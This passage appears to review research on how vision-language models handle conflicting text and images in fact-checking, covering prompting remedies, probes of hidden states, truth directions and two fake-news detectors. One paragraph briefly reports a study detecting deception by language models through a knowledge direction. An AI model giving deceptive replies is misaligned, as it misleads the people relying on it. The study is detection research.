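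On arithmetic, five of six open models shifted more when the text was damaged than when the image was, but on charts all six shifted more when the image was damaged. The reversal remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each kind of damage reduced the model's accuracy, and after they replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables. Two commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, showed the same pattern on charts.

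In the arithmetic test, the model has to choose which of two problems to solve, whereas in the chart test both sources address one question, which is closer to a fact-check. Question complexity also had an effect in *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025), where models favoured text on simple questions and moved towards images as questions became more complex. Depending on the model and task, the gap between image-based and text-based answers ranged from 57 points in favour of the image to 85 in favour of the text.

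### Which prompts help

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) compared several ways of keeping false text from changing a model's answer. They used 499 WHOOPS pictures and 499 ordinary ones. For the WHOOPS pictures, the false text supported what one would normally expect, so the model had to favor the image over both the text and its own prior to answer correctly.

The standard prompt already told the model to prioritize the image. The alternatives were a step-by-step comparison of image and text, a stronger instruction to prefer the image, and a two-stage procedure in which the model first describes the image and a second call then weighs that description against the text. The researchers ran the two-stage procedure both with and without the false text in the first stage. The table gives accuracy on WHOOPS pictures.

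| Model | No text | False text, standard prompt | Stronger instruction | Step by step | Two stages, text withheld at first | Two stages, text shown from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 50.5% | 48.1% | 84.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 62.3% | 55.1% | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 68.3% | 39.5% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 65.1% | 79.9% | 71.7% |
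| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3% | 66.7% | 80.8% | 46.2% | 86.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 55.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |

The stronger instruction was the simplest remedy and helped five of the six models by 14 to 43 points. Step-by-step comparison helped three models and hurt the other three. The two-stage procedure with the text withheld gave the best result for four models, but Qwen3-Instruct did worse with it than with the standard prompt. Withholding the text was especially important for GPT-5.1. Most of the other models gained more from the split into two stages than from withholding the text.

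Five of the six models did better with a false text than with none, so something besides deference to text is involved. The questions have an obvious answer from general knowledge, and a model given only a picture and a question may answer about the typical case. A text, or the accompanying instruction to prioritise the image, may make it clearer that the question is about this particular picture.

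The wording of the false text mattered too. Gemini 3 Flash had written the original texts. When Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with the standard prompt instead of 7.9%. The two-stage procedure still helped, raising the score to 85.0%, but the failure in the table was partly due to the style of Gemini's texts.

### When the picture and a false caption agree

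In these conflict tests, the picture supports one answer and the text another. The flood photograph does show a flood, as its caption says, and only the caption's date and place are false. A model could therefore follow the picture in every CLEVR-CONFLICT item and still have no basis for rejecting this caption.

Giving the picture more weight could make the verdict worse if the model treats the water and the submerged cars as support for the whole claim, including its date. In the formula by Barua and colleagues, a photograph that is irrelevant to the date should contribute no evidence about it, whatever its weight. Suppose instead that the photograph contributes −1 to the log-odds of "refuted" over "supported", and the news page contributes +2. With equal weights of 1 and no prior, the chance of "refuted" is 73%. Doubling the photograph's weight lowers it to 50%.

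The two-stage procedure has a similar weakness. Its second prompt allows the model to rely on the text or general knowledge when, according to the description, the relevant evidence is not visible. Without the news page, the model could therefore accept the date in the caption. Most of these tests also score a choice between two answers, so "not enough information", the right verdict in that situation, is not an option.

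The experiments apply more directly to the shop sign. If the sign names the city where the photographer took the picture, the image does contradict the caption. The caption states its city in plain text, while the model has to read the sign from a few image tokens. On scanned documents, which depend on similarly fine detail, the mildest blur that Barua and colleagues used was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's. A model might therefore accept the caption's city even if a sharper copy of the photograph would refute it.

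A contradiction between two texts, the caption and the eight-year-old news page, settles the case. The picture mainly serves to establish that the page and the post show the same photograph, a step that none of these experiments tests. In other cases the picture itself is false, as with the AI-generated images that circulated after the Nepal floods. If a true report contradicted such an image, a model that always followed the picture would reject the report.

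## What probes find in models reading real fact-checks

In published fact-checks, the evidence can run to many paragraphs, and the picture may have little to do with the verdict. *Multimodal Fact-Checking with Vision Language Models* (Cekinel, Karagoz and Çöltekin, 2025) was an early attempt to find out what a VLM's hidden states contain when the model reads such material. The three researchers released the study in December 2024 and presented it at the COLING conference in January 2025. They trained probes to predict the fact-checkers' verdicts, and compared vectors in which the VLM had already combined text and picture with separate vectors for each.

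### The claims and the classifier

The claims came from two datasets. *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation* (2022) introduced Mocheg, which has 15,601 claims, 33,880 paragraphs of text evidence and 12,112 images. Mocheg's claims come from PolitiFact and Snopes, two American fact-checking sites, and its evidence comes from articles the sites' journalists cited. Each claim is labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", but the third label also covers claims the sites rated as mixtures of true and false.

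Factify2 has 50,000 claims. The true ones come from tweets by Indian and American news agencies, and the false ones come from fact-checking sites. Cekinel and colleagues merged its five labels into the same three. They left out claims without text evidence or an image, and tested on 1,655 claims from Mocheg and 7,273 from Factify2.

They used three VLMs. Qwen-VL and Idefics2 compress each picture into a fixed number of tokens, while PaliGemma, with 3 billion parameters, projects the patch vectors directly. For each input, the researchers took the last layer's hidden states h₁ to hₙ at all n positions and averaged them, a step called mean pooling:

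v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

They then trained a small classifier with two linear layers and left the VLM unchanged. The first layer shrinks each vector to a common length of 128 to 512 numbers. The classifier joins the results, and the second layer turns them into a score for each label.

In intrinsic fusion, as Cekinel and colleagues call it, the VLM reads a text and its picture in one run, so its attention heads can combine them. It does one run for the claim and its picture, and another for the text evidence and its picture. In extrinsic fusion, separate runs turn the text and picture into vectors, which only the classifier combines. Some of these vectors came from the language model and image encoder used to build the VLM, and others came from running the VLM itself on the text and picture separately.

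They scored the classifier with macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The F1 for "refuted", for example, combines the share of "refuted" answers that are correct with the share of refuted claims that the classifier labels as refuted. Random guessing on three equally common labels would score about 0.33.

Cekinel and colleagues found that extrinsic input, which keeps the vectors separate, beat intrinsic fusion in five of six comparisons. With Idefics2, the best extrinsic input reached a macro-F1 of 0.528 on Mocheg and 0.670 on Factify2, compared with 0.501 and 0.524 for intrinsic fusion. Extrinsic input also did better with Qwen-VL on both datasets and with PaliGemma on Factify2. On Mocheg, PaliGemma did better with intrinsic fusion, scoring 0.519 compared with 0.497 for the best extrinsic input.

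### Do VLMs combine text and pictures badly?

Cekinel and colleagues conclude only that separate vectors usually scored higher within their framework. Their experiment gives little support for the broader claim that VLMs are bad at combining text and pictures.

The comparison is imperfect because the inputs differ as well as the fusion method. The intrinsic scores above are for the claim and evidence together, while Idefics2's best extrinsic vectors came from the model reading the claim and the picture separately, with no text evidence. The table of the VLMs' macro-F1 scores pairs columns that cover roughly the same content.

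| Model and dataset | Claim and picture in one run | Claim and picture in separate runs | With evidence, each text alongside its picture | With evidence, all text in one run and pictures in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, Mocheg | 0.463 | 0.502 | 0.487 | 0.514 |
| Idefics2, Mocheg | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.501 | 0.509 |
| PaliGemma, Mocheg | 0.485 | 0.465 | 0.519 | 0.475 |
| Qwen-VL, Factify2 | 0.418 | 0.589 | 0.481 | 0.620 |
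| Idefics2, Factify2 | 0.471 | 0.670 | 0.524 | 0.564 |
| PaliGemma, Factify2 | 0.429 | 0.396 | 0.495 | 0.435 |

With evidence included, Idefics2's advantage from separate runs shrinks to 0.008 on Mocheg and 0.040 on Factify2. The Mocheg difference is too small to be meaningful, since even a simple percentage near 50% has a standard error of about 0.012 on 1,655 claims. PaliGemma now does better with fusion on both datasets, but its Factify2 result is doubtful because the classifier with separate vectors almost never identified "not enough information" correctly.

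Even these pairs don't isolate the effect of fusion. In the first pair, the classifier gets one vector for the fused input but two for the separate runs, which gives it more weights to train in the separate case. In the second pair, the VLM reads the claim and the text evidence together in the separate arrangement but in different runs in the fused one. For the flood photograph, "intrinsic fusion" would mean that the VLM reads the caption with the post's photograph, and then the old news page with that page's photograph. The two dates would never appear in the same run, so only the classifier could compare them, using one average from each run.

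A bigger problem is that a classifier may be able to identify Factify2's refuted claims by the websites they came from. When Idefics2 read the claim and picture separately instead of together, F1 for refuted claims rose from 0.516 to 0.982, which accounts for nearly four fifths of the gain in macro-F1. The classifier had no text evidence, so it is very unlikely to have reached that score by judging whether the claims were true. On Mocheg, where true and false claims come from the same two sites, the same input gave an F1 of only 0.578 for refuted claims.

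Cekinel and colleagues suggest that scores on Factify2 may be high because its true and false claims come from different sources. A classifier could learn to recognise a fact-checking site by its writing style, or perhaps by a logo or a typical image layout. Separate vectors may preserve these traces of the source better than fused ones, and so score higher without being more useful for judging claims. This shortcut would fail on the flood photograph, which is a genuine press photograph. Training one classifier on only the pictures and another on only the claims would show whether the traces are in the pictures, the claims or both.

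Fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. PaliGemma reached an F1 of 0.997 for refuted claims after Cekinel and colleagues fine-tuned it on Factify2 with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small added matrices. This model did get text evidence, but Factify2's evidence consists of the fact-checkers' own justifications, so the text may more or less state the verdict.

### What an average leaves out

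Mean pooling could also hide a successful combination of text and picture. According to *Process then Retrieve* (2026), PaliGemma-3B has 1,024 image tokens. Suppose the flood caption has 25 tokens, three of which give the date. Those three tokens make up 12% of the average when the model processes the caption alone, but only 0.3% when it processes the picture too. If the model encoded a mismatch only at those tokens, the classifier might not be able to detect it. But PaliGemma is the model whose fused vectors did comparatively well, so dilution can't be the whole explanation.

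Using the last layer is questionable too. Training shapes its hidden states to predict the next token at each position, so their average may reflect which words are likely to follow more than whether the claim is true. Some later detectors avoid both choices. For example, the detector in *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (2026) uses hidden states from every layer and selects the relevant tokens.

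The score depends on the classifier as well as the vectors. On Idefics2's fused vectors for Mocheg claims and their pictures, the two-layer classifier scored 0.485, a linear support vector machine scored 0.402, and a method that uses the labels of the seven most similar training claims scored 0.322. A low score can therefore mean that the classifier missed information in the vectors.

In *Encoded but Not Routed*, Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026) later tested some of these choices on 162 claims from scientific papers, each of which a table or chart either supports or refutes. They presented the same data as a table and as four kinds of chart. They trained linear probes at every layer of three VLMs, once on activations averaged over all positions and once on the answer position alone. They also trained probes on runs with the claim but no evidence. The table gives the best AUROC (0.5 is guessing,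 1 is perfect) for the basic bar chart.

| Model | Average over all positions | Answer position | Claim without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.883 | 0.619 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.889 | 0.722 | 0.674 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.868 | 0.633 | 0.620 |

Here the averages preserved far more information about the correct label than the answer position did. With tables as evidence, which the models received as text, probes did better at the answer position (0.72–0.83) than on the averages (0.65–0.70). The layer mattered mainly at the answer position. In the largest model, probes at that position did best on charts in early layers and fell towards chance in late ones, while probes on the averages worked in every layer. So neither mean pooling nor using the last layer necessarily ruins a probe, but a researcher who tries only one combination of position and layer could easily draw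 the wrong conclusion.

Kumar and colleagues interpret the gap as a routing failure, in which the model encodes the chart's information but doesn't bring it to the position where it predicts the verdict. On charts, the probes classified more claims correctly than the models did. When the researchers shuffled the labels 1,000 times, the probes' accuracy stayed around 50%, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the result.

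The probes on claims without evidence rule out wording as the main source of the signal, but the charts could be a source. The image comes before the claim in the prompt, so in these models the image tokens contain no information about the claim. If those tokens dominate the average, a probe may be detecting visual features that correlate with refuted claims, rather than the result of comparing the chart with the claim. Probes on the averages work even in the earliest layers, where the model has had little opportunity to compare the two, which makes this more likely. A probe trained on the charts without the claims would show whether the charts alone produce the signal.

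### Real pictures often add nothing

A fact-checking model may be right to ignore the picture. Cekinel and colleagues tried to measure how much pictures help by asking models directly for verdicts. On Mocheg, Idefics2 scored a macro-F1 of 0.517 with text and image, while Mistral-7B, the text-only language model inside it, scored 0.334. But Idefics2 has also had further training on many tasks, so the gap can't be credited to the picture alone. The picture seemed to hurt Qwen-VL, which scored 0.275 against 0.321 for its language model. PaliGemma declined to answer most of the time and gave a usable verdict on only 320 of the 1,655 claims.

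A cleaner comparison is to test the same model with and without the image. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) did this on Mocheg with four VLMs, which always received the text evidence that fact-checkers had selected. The table shows their accuracy.

| Model | Text only | With the fact-checkers' picture | With a picture from automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.9% | 50.6% | 49.0% |
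| Llama-3.2-11B | 49.6% | 46.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 63.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 62.0% | 59.6% |

All four models did slightly worse with the picture, and worse still when an automatic search had chosen it. On the validation set, the fact-checkers' picture corrected GPT-4o's verdict on 51 claims and made a correct verdict wrong on 61. Two annotators examined the pictures for these 112 claims and judged 80 unnecessary, because they repeated the text or showed something irrelevant, such as a portrait of the person in the claim. One of the necessary pictures was a still from *The Simpsons*, for a claim about what a character says in an episode.

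Mocheg is therefore a poor dataset for testing how well VLMs combine text and pictures. If most pictures add nothing, even combining them perfectly with the text would hardly raise the score, and a classifier may do better when it can ignore the picture's vector. Mocheg's claims are also text only, with pictures as part of the evidence, whereas the flood caption is a claim about the picture itself.

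### From decoding a label to explaining a verdict

Even a better probe would not show how a VLM reaches its verdict. Cekinel and colleagues trained their classifier to predict the fact-checkers' labels rather than the VLM's answers, and the vectors came from runs in which the VLM did not have both a claim and evidence to compare, or did not have all the pictures. The VLM might not use the information the classifier finds. Similarly, the models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied sometimes named the wrong colour even though probes could decode the right one.

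To test whether a model uses what a probe finds to reach its verdict, researchers have to intervene on the model. For judgments about safety, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues computed a direction in the hidden states that separates safe from unsafe inputs, and checked how well it predicted both the correct label and the model's own verdict. They then removed the direction from five neighbouring layers to test whether the verdict depended on it. The same steps would work for "supported" and "refuted", provided that the direction did not just separate news agencies from fact-checking sites.

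The causal studies described here use simpler tasks than real fact-checks, and even on these tasks the results can depend on how researchers read out the answer. Testa and colleagues had models choose between two video descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL was right about the order of events 77% of the time when it answered with a letter, but 43% of the time when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two full sentences, possibly because some expressions of time are more probable than others. The team's knockout experiments used the full-sentence comparison. Real claims differ in length and wording far more than these pairs do, so such effects are harder to avoid with real claims.

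Some researchers who work on real image-text claims instead remove parts of the software around the model. *Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in the AVerImaTeC competition. The system collects evidence with a text search, a search using only the image, and a search using both the image and the claim, then passes everything to a VLM for the verdict. Removing the image-only search made the least difference, while removing either of the others sharply lowered the scores.

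In a version of the system with Qwen3-VL-8B, shrinking all images to an eighth of their size left the scores similar and cut the time per claim from 475 to 76 seconds. The verdicts therefore seem to depend little on fine visual detail, such as the lettering on a distant shop sign. But the scores could hide exceptions, because a model can often refute a claim from the text evidence alone.

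## Whether hidden states hold a better verdict than the model gives

Kumar and colleagues found that, with charts as evidence, their probes classified scientific claims more accurately than the models did. A fact-checker might therefore want to ignore a model's answer and take the verdict from its hidden states. Researchers disagree about whether this would work in general, and most of the evidence comes from text-only language models.

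### Truth directions

A truth direction is a vector along which the hidden states of true and false statements separate. In the simplest method, researchers average the hidden states of many true statements and subtract the average for false ones. They then score a new statement by how far its hidden state lies along this direction. Earlier studies found that one direction can work across unrelated subjects. For example, the same direction can separate the true statement "2 + 2 = 4" from the false statement "Rome is the capital of France."

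*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests how such directions arise in training. False statements tend to occur together, so a model that represents one statement as false can better predict the next. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance.

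The researchers trained a one-layer model on short sequences that named two subjects and an attribute of each, such as a country and its capital followed by a politician and his nationality. In 99% of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest they were random. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches but began to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches.

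The separation comes from comparing a memorised attribute with the one in the text. The model adds a vector for the memorised attribute and subtracts one for the attribute in the text, so the vectors largely cancel when the attributes match. This leaves a shorter vector after a true statement than after a false one. Normalisation then rescales every hidden state to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a linear separation and makes the model more confident about the next attribute after a true statement.

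Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model, behaved as this account predicts. The correct word was about 4.6 times less probable after false sentences than after true ones, and steering the hidden states towards "true" tended to make it more probable again. Ravfogel and colleagues say their mechanism may be one of several. In their toy model, "true" means only that an attribute usually accompanies a subject in the training data. Such a direction could reflect that Rome is not the capital of France, but not that a caption about yesterday's flood names the wrong city.

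### Scoring a claim without asking for a verdict

*Latent Fact-Checking* (Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to claims from real fact-checks. The researchers compute the direction from two versions of each claim, rather than from separate sets of true and false claims. Both versions ask whether the claim is true or false and include an answer, "True" in one and "False" in the other. The researchers average the hidden state at the last token over all claims for each answer, then subtract one average from the other. The claim's topic and length cannot affect the difference, because they are the same in both versions.

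To score a new claim, the method runs the model on the claim alone, without the question, and projects the model's last hidden state onto the direction. A small neural network turns the projection into a label.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. For two training claims, the states after "True" are (5, 4) and (3, 6), and both states after "False" are (1, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new claim with the hidden state (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If most true training claims scored above 1 and most false ones below 1, the network would label the new claim true. A claim with the hidden state (−2, 4) also scores 2.0, because the method discards everything at right angles to the direction.

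The direction therefore captures the difference between two answers, not between true and false claims. The researchers use the fact-checkers' labels only later, to choose the best layer and train the small network.

The study tested eleven models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters on three datasets, using 200 claims from each dataset for training and 100 for testing. LIAR contains short political statements rated by PolitiFact. FACTors covers claims from 39 fact-checking organisations. AVeriTeC pairs real claims with evidence from the web, but the models received only the claims. The table shows accuracy averaged across the models.

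| Dataset | Prompt without examples | Prompt with examples | Projection onto the direction | Models in which the projection beat both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTors | 54.2% | 57.5% | 72.4% | 11 of 11 |
| LIAR | 55.9% | 57.4% | 66.6% | 10 of 11 |
| AVeriTeC | 58.7% | 60.7% | 62.3% | 5 of 11 |

With 100 test claims, each model's accuracy has a standard error of almost 5 points, so small differences for one model could be chance. But the average gains on FACTors and LIAR are too consistent to be chance.

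Barcelos and colleagues attribute the weak result on AVeriTeC to its labels, which depend on evidence outside the claim. A plausible claim can be false because of a document the model never received. In the three models with about a billion parameters, going from 10 to 200 training claims raised accuracy on FACTors from about 60% to 75%, but accuracy on AVeriTeC stayed between 55% and 60%. They add that AVeriTeC has more refuted claims and more varied topics, which may make its direction noisier.

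The flood caption is an extreme case of the same problem because a sentence with a city and yesterday's date contains no evidence that the photograph is eight years old.

But this explanation is incomplete, because PolitiFact's journalists also needed outside evidence to rate the claims in LIAR. The datasets may differ mainly in how well a claim's wording and topic predict its label. Comparing model sizes on LIAR also suggests this. The projection was 65% accurate in both the smallest model (270 million parameters) and the largest (12 billion). The largest model stores far more facts, so it should have done better if the direction measured factual knowledge. On AVeriTeC, the largest model did do better, with 69% accuracy against 52% for the smallest.

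The comparison with prompts can't settle this, because the small network learned from 200 labelled claims, while the prompts contained a few examples or none. The network therefore had a much better chance to pick up patterns specific to each dataset. A simple classifier trained on the words of the same 200 claims would show how much the wording contributes. Projecting the hidden states onto random directions instead of the truth direction would show whether the truth direction matters.

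### The dispute over hidden knowledge

Other studies suggest that models encode more information than appears in their answers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states with only a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model did in its text answers. The advantage was largest for less common statistics.

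In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) greatly improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions by using models' hidden states to choose the answers. They used 50 questions to compute the average difference between the hidden states after right and wrong answers. For each new question, they chose the answer whose hidden state lay furthest in the direction of this difference. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, this raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 48% to 80% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 46% to 59%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, a direction computed from that test's own questions raised Llama's accuracy from 29% to 80%.

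However, the lower figures are a poor measure of what these models would answer. They come from the average probability of each answer's words after the question, without showing the model the other options. A fairer baseline for the direction would be to show the model all the options and have it reply with a letter, so that it could compare them. Scoring the answers without their questions would also be a useful check. If the direction still picked out the right ones, it would be responding to their style, which is a particular risk on TruthfulQA because its true answers may sound more cautious than popular misconceptions.

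Some of the results in *Correctness Is a Direction* also count against a general sense of truth. The directions for different tests were nearly at right angles in most models. In the three smallest models, the ARC direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for TruthfulQA's own direction, and it lowered accuracy on a test of sentence completion by 11 to 27 points. Using the ARC direction to choose among five freely written answers to trivia questions gave an accuracy of 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% of the model's default answers, although at least one of the five was right for 46.7% of questions.

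Hidden states may also predict errors because they reflect the model's confidence, which its output probabilities already show. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. The remaining signal gives hidden states an advantage over output confidence, but its size varied with architecture and training.

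The practical gain from using hidden states can be small. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added them to an error detector that already used information from the output. This raised the AUROC by 0.03 and 0.06 for two models on multiple-choice questions, but by no more than 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers exist, where the detector was already close to perfect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states were at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt at predicting whether an answer was correct, a difference within the noise. The paper explains that a model has to represent its decision to refuse a question, but not whether its answer is correct.

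Even if a probe really is more accurate than the model, that would not show that the model knows the truth and states something false. The talk *Cognitive Dissonance* describes a typical case in which a model is 70% accurate and a probe 75%. The probe could still be wrong on claims that the model gets right. For example, out of 100 claims, both might be right on 60, only the model on 10 and only the probe on 15. A fact-checker who used the probe's verdicts instead of the model's would then avoid 15 errors but make 10 new ones.

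### Visual evidence that goes unused

The case that models hold information they don't use is stronger when the answer is visible in a picture. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in everyday photographs. When a model called a red traffic light green, for example, they wanted to know whether its image tokens encoded that the light was red.

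The method applies the logit lens to the image tokens that cover the object. At each layer, it measures how many of the other possible colours rank below the right one. A logistic regression combines these scores across layers and predicts whether evidence for the right colour is present. A second probe tests whether the tokens in that region represent the object itself, and both probes must succeed. The image comes before the question, so the image tokens cannot have taken the answer from the prompt. The best probes together had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

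The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since probes make mistakes, the researchers also derived a lower bound on the share of errors in which the evidence is really present. Call this share u, and let N be the share of errors in which the probes find nothing. The evidence is absent in a share 1 − u of the errors, and the probes correctly find nothing in some fraction r of these. Those cases alone contribute r × (1 − u) to N, so:

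N ≥ r × (1 − u), and therefore u ≥ 1 − N / r

Nobody can measure r directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. The researchers instead add noise to the object, measure how often the probes then find nothing, and assume that r is at least that high. For LLaVA, N is 15.6%, and the published bound implies that the probes found nothing in about 69% of the noisy images. If that assumption holds, at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors involve unused evidence (1 − 0.156 / 0.693 = 0.775). The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

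The assumption could fail because, on a clear photograph, the probes might guess the right colour from a cue such as the object's usual colour, which noise could also hide. The probes would then miss the right colour more often in noisy images than in clear ones that lack the evidence, and the true share could be lower than the bound.

Calling the evidence "unused" may also be too strong for some of these errors. The right colour can outrank nine of ten rivals and still rank below the colour the model named. In such a case, the image tokens contain some evidence for the right answer but more for the wrong one.

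When the researchers increased the attention from all text tokens to the object's region, they corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found the evidence and 12% of the others, which supports their interpretation. But about three quarters of the first group remained uncorrected, and someone has to mark the object before the method can be used. The safety experiments by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no verdicts can fail in the same way.

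Relations between objects are harder to probe than colours. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, drew simple diagrams with five labelled nodes joined by arrows. Qwen3-VL-8B named a node's colour correctly in 95.5% of cases, but scored close to chance (50%) when asked which way an arrow pointed (53.9%) or whether a path connected two nodes through a third (55.9%).

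The first probes used shortcuts at some positions. When the task was to report the colour of node A, a probe on an image patch could reach 100% accuracy by outputting whatever colour the patch contained, without identifying the node. The researchers solved this by adding diagrams without node A and training the probes to detect that it was missing.

With this correction, probes still decoded arrow direction better than chance, and path information slightly better, so Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the model has signals it fails to use. The evidence for these two properties is weak because each layer's score for image positions comes from the most accurate position in each test set. With 200 diagrams per set, the accuracy of a guessing probe varies by about 3.5 points from one position to the next, so the best of hundreds of positions will usually be above 50%.

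The researchers also replaced the hidden states at positions where the probes did well with an average state. This lowered accuracy on node shape by up to 56 points more than replacing random positions did, so the model uses that information. For arrow direction and paths, the test was uninformative because accuracy was already too close to chance to fall. A more informative test would be to strengthen the decoded signal and check whether the answers improve.

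Information can also be present in a form that the rest of the system can't use. *Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied image encoders such as CLIP, which score how well a caption matches a picture. When captions differed only in which object was on the left, CLIP's score picked the right one 49.6% of the time. The researchers located both objects in the encoder's features and subtracted their positions, which identified the direction much more accurately without further training. Because the researchers supplied the rule for comparing positions, this shows that the encoder had kept the positions, but not that it had identified a caption as false.

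### Telling knowledge from topic and style

If a model's hidden state encodes whether a claim is true, it should change when the facts change and the wording stays the same. A probe that has learned only the topic or style of false claims will give the same score before and after the change.

Removing information about wording can help show whether hidden states reflect a model's knowledge. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) did this with a "knowledge direction" for detecting deception by language models. Removing the component that reflected wording lowered the direction's score on the full dataset from 0.865 to 0.349. It hardly changed the score of 0.793 on a subset where the honest and deceptive replies had identical text. However, the replies in that subset answered different questions, so the direction might have been detecting the questions rather than the model's knowledge.

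Claims about events after a model's training ended would be a stricter test of the method of Barcelos and colleagues. A text-only model can't have stored whether a river flooded yesterday. If the projection still beat chance on such claims, it would have to be using their wording, topic or general plausibility. Until someone runs this test, the 72% on FACTors is better understood as the result of predicting from the claim's text than as evidence of a verdict the model has reached but not expressed.

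Researchers can test whether a model relies on a picture by keeping the caption and replacing the picture with an unrelated one. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6, using the probabilities it gave to competing captions. On one test of who is doing what to whom, accuracy was 94.0% with the right pictures and 88.4% with unrelated ones, so the model could get most of the answers from the captions alone. On left and right, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 49.3%, which shows that the model needed the picture.

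The same approach would work for the flood photograph. Researchers could pair one caption with a photograph and news page that support it, and with another photograph and page that refute it. Each city, date and turn of phrase would have to appear equally often in true and false pairs, so that a probe that only recognised the style of false captions would do no better than chance. The probe would also need testing on cities and news sites absent from its training data. It would have to use the layers after the model has processed both the caption and the evidence, since a probe with access to separate representations of the caption and the page might be making the comparison itself. If such a probe succeeded where the model's verdict was wrong, the model would have combined the caption with the evidence and then failed to use the result.

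## Two fake-news detectors that use inner layers and attention heads

Some developers now build fake-news detectors that use the internals of a VLM, not only its answers. These detectors label a post with a picture as real or fake, usually without searching for evidence. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and lists interpretability among its open problems. Two detectors from 2026, MLCCD and HMDR, start from a Qwen model fine-tuned with LoRA. MLCCD adds a network that reads the hidden states of every layer, and HMDR adjusts the attention heads. The two papers share their lead researchers and include unusually direct tests of whether a detector compares the text with the picture.

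### How MLCCD builds its evidence

*Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* notes that a false post may match its picture in almost every respect but contradict it in one detail. Averaging over all tokens can dilute that detail, as may have happened in the probes on fact-check data. The researchers fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B to answer "real" or "fake", then freeze it and train the network of their detector, MLCCD, on the model's hidden states.

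The network begins by scoring how relevant each token is to the verdict. It compares the token's hidden state in the last layer with the hidden state at the answer position:

relevance = (projected token state · projected answer state) / √d

The projections are learned, and d is the length of the projected vectors. MLCCD keeps the 30% of image tokens with the highest scores. It keeps 30% of text tokens on Weibo (Chinese social media posts), 10% on Pheme (tweets) and 2.5% on AMG, which has much longer texts.

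At each layer, the network then measures how much each remaining token's hidden state has changed since the previous layer and keeps the half that changed most. It combines the kept tokens by weighted average into one text vector and one image vector per layer. The researchers assume that a large change means the layer has added information. This is plausible, but a layer can also change a token's state for reasons unrelated to whether the post is true.

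Finally, the network combines the text vector t and the image vector v in two ways, number by number:

agreement input = [t × v, (t + v) / 2]

conflict input = [|t − v|, t − v]

Suppose t is (2, 1) and v is (2, −1). The agreement input is then (4, −1) and (2, 0), while both halves of the conflict input are (0, 2). The first number in each half is 0 because text and image match there, and the second is 2 because they differ by 2. Small networks turn these inputs into an agreement vector and a conflict vector for each layer. One router selects the four most useful layers for agreement, and another does the same for conflict. A classifier then combines the results with the state at the answer position.

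The names "agreement" and "conflict" describe these formulas, and training doesn't check whether the vectors actually measure agreement or conflict. The only labels are "real" and "fake", which don't indicate whether a post contains a contradiction. Training applies a small penalty when the two vectors are similar, but the conflict vector may still encode any difference between text and image that helps predict the label.

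### Six more correct posts

On Pheme, MLCCD was 93.25% accurate, compared with 91.69% for the plain LoRA-tuned model. The gains on AMG (89.47% to 90.37%) and Weibo (95.02% to 95.28%) were smaller. Pheme's test set has only 385 posts, so the difference there is six posts. MLCCD caught nine more fake posts but mislabelled three more real ones.

All of these results come from a single random seed, and the gain on Pheme depends on the settings. The researchers tried ten other settings on Pheme, such as keeping more image tokens or using seven layers instead of four, and five did no better than the plain model. The accuracy scores are therefore weak evidence that separating agreement from conflict helps.

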